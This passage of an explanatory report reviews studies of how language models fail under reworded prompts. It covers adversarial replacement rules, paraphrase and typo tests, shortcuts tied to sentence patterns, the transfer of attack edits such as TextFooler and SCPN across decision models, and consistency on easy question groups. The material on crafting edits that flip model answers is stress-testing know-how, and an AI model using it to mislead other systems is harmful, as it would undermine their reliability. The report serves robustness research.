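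The figures overstate the effect of a typical edit because they use the worst edit in each group. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, and might have lost less with more reasoning. The edits were mostly fair, as judges found that 99.8% of the cases they checked kept all the information needed to answer.

*Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) gives similar evidence for random disruptions of the prompt, which reduced the accuracy of all seven models tested. The relative loss ranged from 6.9% for GPT-5-nano (2025) to 35.7% for Gemma-2-2B (2024). The loss for LLaMA-3.2-1B (2024) was not statistically significant.

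Paraphrases had little effect on any model in the table except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's rewording may standardise a question and make it easier, which could hide some of the harm. Several other studies from 2026 also found that rewording made little difference:

- *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, compared 262 prompts with paraphrases and detected no reliable shift in the behaviour of four models.
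- *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether chatbots misuse stored facts about a user. On 50 paraphrased items, one failure rate moved from 36% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), from 70% to 64% for Llama 4 Maverick (2025) and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro (2025).
- *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that typos changed only 1–2% of a small 2026 model's answers on 150 examples from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations.

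These null results make it unlikely that ordinary rewording causes large losses in general, but they are less informative about particular rules. Most of the published SEARs flipped 1% to 4% of correct answers. A rule that changed 2% of answers would affect about five out of 262, or one out of 50. The first two studies also compared overall rates, in which new errors and corrected ones can cancel out.

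### Separating wording from chance

Romanou and colleagues tried to measure how much of a model's success or failure depends on the wording. They recorded each answer Y as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, then divided its variance into two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The second part comes from questions that a model answers correctly under some edits and wrongly under others. If the model answers a question correctly under a share p of the edits, the variance for that question is p(1 − p). This is zero when the model is always right or always wrong, and highest, at 0.25, when it is right half the time.

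Suppose a test has two questions, and a model always answers the first correctly but the second only half the time. The average variance within a question is 0.125 and the variance between the two questions is 0.0625, so two thirds of the total variance is within questions. For the models in the study, this share was as high as one half.

However, Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once. A language model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and their calculation counts this random variation as sensitivity to wording, so they treat their estimate as an upper limit. Separating the effect of wording from random variation requires running identical prompts repeatedly.

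### Shortcuts learned from training data

New searches can also look for accidental associations like the one that made "nobody" effective. Shaib and colleagues created their link between sentence patterns and subjects in three sizes of OLMo 2 (2024–25). When the pattern came from another subject, accuracy fell from 93% to 42% in the model with 1 billion parameters and from 92% to 51% in the one with 7 billion. The drop was larger still in the model with 13 billion, so larger models did not consistently resist the shortcut better.

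Size did help with free paraphrases within the same subject, where accuracy rose from 53% for the smallest model to 84% for the largest. The usual sentence pattern alone was usually not enough to produce a correct answer. When random words filled the pattern, the three models completed only 13% to 24% of facts correctly on average, though Shaib and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern as "Where is Paris located?".

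The evidence that released models have learned such shortcuts is weaker. On e-SNLI, the researchers replaced words in the instructions with synonyms and compared familiar patterns with unfamiliar ones:

| Model | Familiar pattern | Unfamiliar pattern |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B (2024) | 61% | 46% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 44% | 21% |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 53% | 22% |
| Llama-4-Maverick (2025) | 84% | 81% |

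Shaib and colleagues could not see which patterns were in the commercial models' training data, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered the prompt correctly in its original wording, and as unfamiliar otherwise. The unfamiliar group therefore consists of prompts the model had already failed, and many of them would probably stay difficult after a few words were changed. Some gap between the two groups would appear even if sentence patterns had no special link to a subject.

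Llama-4-Maverick's results on tweet sentiment were also erratic. When antonyms replaced words in the instructions, its accuracy was lower with unfamiliar patterns (22%) than with familiar ones (67%), but with paraphrases it was higher with unfamiliar patterns (67%) than with familiar ones (50%). All its scores for familiar patterns are multiples of one sixth, which suggests the test used very few examples. The researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative, and they did not test reasoning models.

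Older models still use more familiar shortcuts. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) analyses 2,320 failures of four specialised models, including DistilBERT and BART-Large (both 2019). Nouns were the most common cause of failure in all four. In news classification, models often relied on agency names such as "AFP" and "Reuters" to choose a topic. A developer could turn this into a failure rule by replacing one agency's name with another's and measuring how often the predicted topic changed.

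### Edits moved between current models

The most direct recent test of transfer uses decision models, which return a choice, a probability or a score without writing text. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked Jev, a decision model released in September 2026. Their methods included TextFooler and SCPN, both from before 2020. They then ran the resulting edits unchanged on five other decision models from 2026.

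The table shows the share of originally correct answers that at least one edit made wrong. The 1,332 inputs averaged between seven and eight edited versions each. For the "checked" figure, an edit counted only if two other language models gave the original correct answer to the edited version.

| Model | Before checking | Checked |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (attacked) | 69.7% | 36.6% |
| KEV | 49.1% | 20.0% |
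| AutoTrust | 48.8% | 12.5% |
| OpenJEV | 45.4% | 12.8% |
| Bosun | 38.9% | 22.5% |
| Liquid D1 | 51.9% | 19.5% |

Many edits transferred, but checking removed between two fifths and three quarters of the apparent successes. Without this checking, transfer would have looked much stronger, as in the tests of fact-checking systems with NSMN's rules. The relationship between two models was also a poor predictor of transfer. AutoTrust learned partly from Jev's outputs, yet it had the lowest transfer rate after checking.

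Random variation might explain some of the failures. To measure it, Lan and colleagues ran each unchanged request eight times on Jev and found fewer errors than the attacks caused in every group of tasks. In some cases, the task mattered more than the choice of model. When the models selected a software function for a request, at most 3.3% of any model's answers changed. When they classified the sentiment of SST film reviews, the checked rate was 73.5% on Jev and between 17% and 39% on the others.

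Lan and colleagues then selected 141 edits, favouring those that had caused errors in several models, and had people review each one. All 24 models not used in the selection made errors on these edits, and the most resistant had a failure rate of 11.4%. The models evidently share failures, but each edit applies to a single input. No one has yet grouped the edits into replacement rules and tested those rules on new inputs, which would make the results comparable with SEARs.

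### Reliability on easy questions

The newest models make few errors on any single attempt, so finding their weaknesses requires testing for inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces 136 groups of four closely related questions. The questions are easy for people, and many are about pictures. The paper tests 18 models released between July and November 2026, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, with each question run six times.

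The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one attempt. The stricter measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in total. If c of the six runs on a question are correct, the chance that four runs drawn from them are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from n. One wrong answer in six reduces this to 5/15, or a third. Kelly and colleagues multiply the results for the four questions in a group. On this measure, the same five models averaged 86%.

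A model that made errors at random would also do much worse on the stricter measure, so the drop alone does not show that there is a failure rule. With a 97% chance of answering correctly each time, such a model would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The real models scored higher because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly, and the other half from questions it answered correctly only on some runs.

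The related questions in a group differ in names, the order of clauses or details of a picture, and sometimes in the correct answer, so they are not always paraphrases. For the 12 best models, failing one question was only weakly associated with failing the others in its group. In 61% to 85% of the groups with any error, the model failed just one question. The models could usually do the task, but something about one version made them fail.

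Different models often failed on the same version of a question. In groups where at least three models made errors, the hardest version accounted for an average of 61% of the errors, compared with 43% if each model's errors had fallen on a random version. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. It produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three versions together produced 11. To turn this into a rule, a researcher would have to work out which difference between the versions matters, make the same change to new questions and measure the error rate.

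One pattern in the errors suggests such an edit. In 8% of the wrong answers, a model answered as if a false premise were true or gave the well-known answer to a familiar puzzle even though the question changed an important detail. Changing a detail of a famous riddle is easy to describe and repeat, and it exposes what Jia and Liang called overstability, where a model keeps its answer when the meaning changes. But the 8% is a share of all the errors, so how often this edit misleads a model has yet to be measured.
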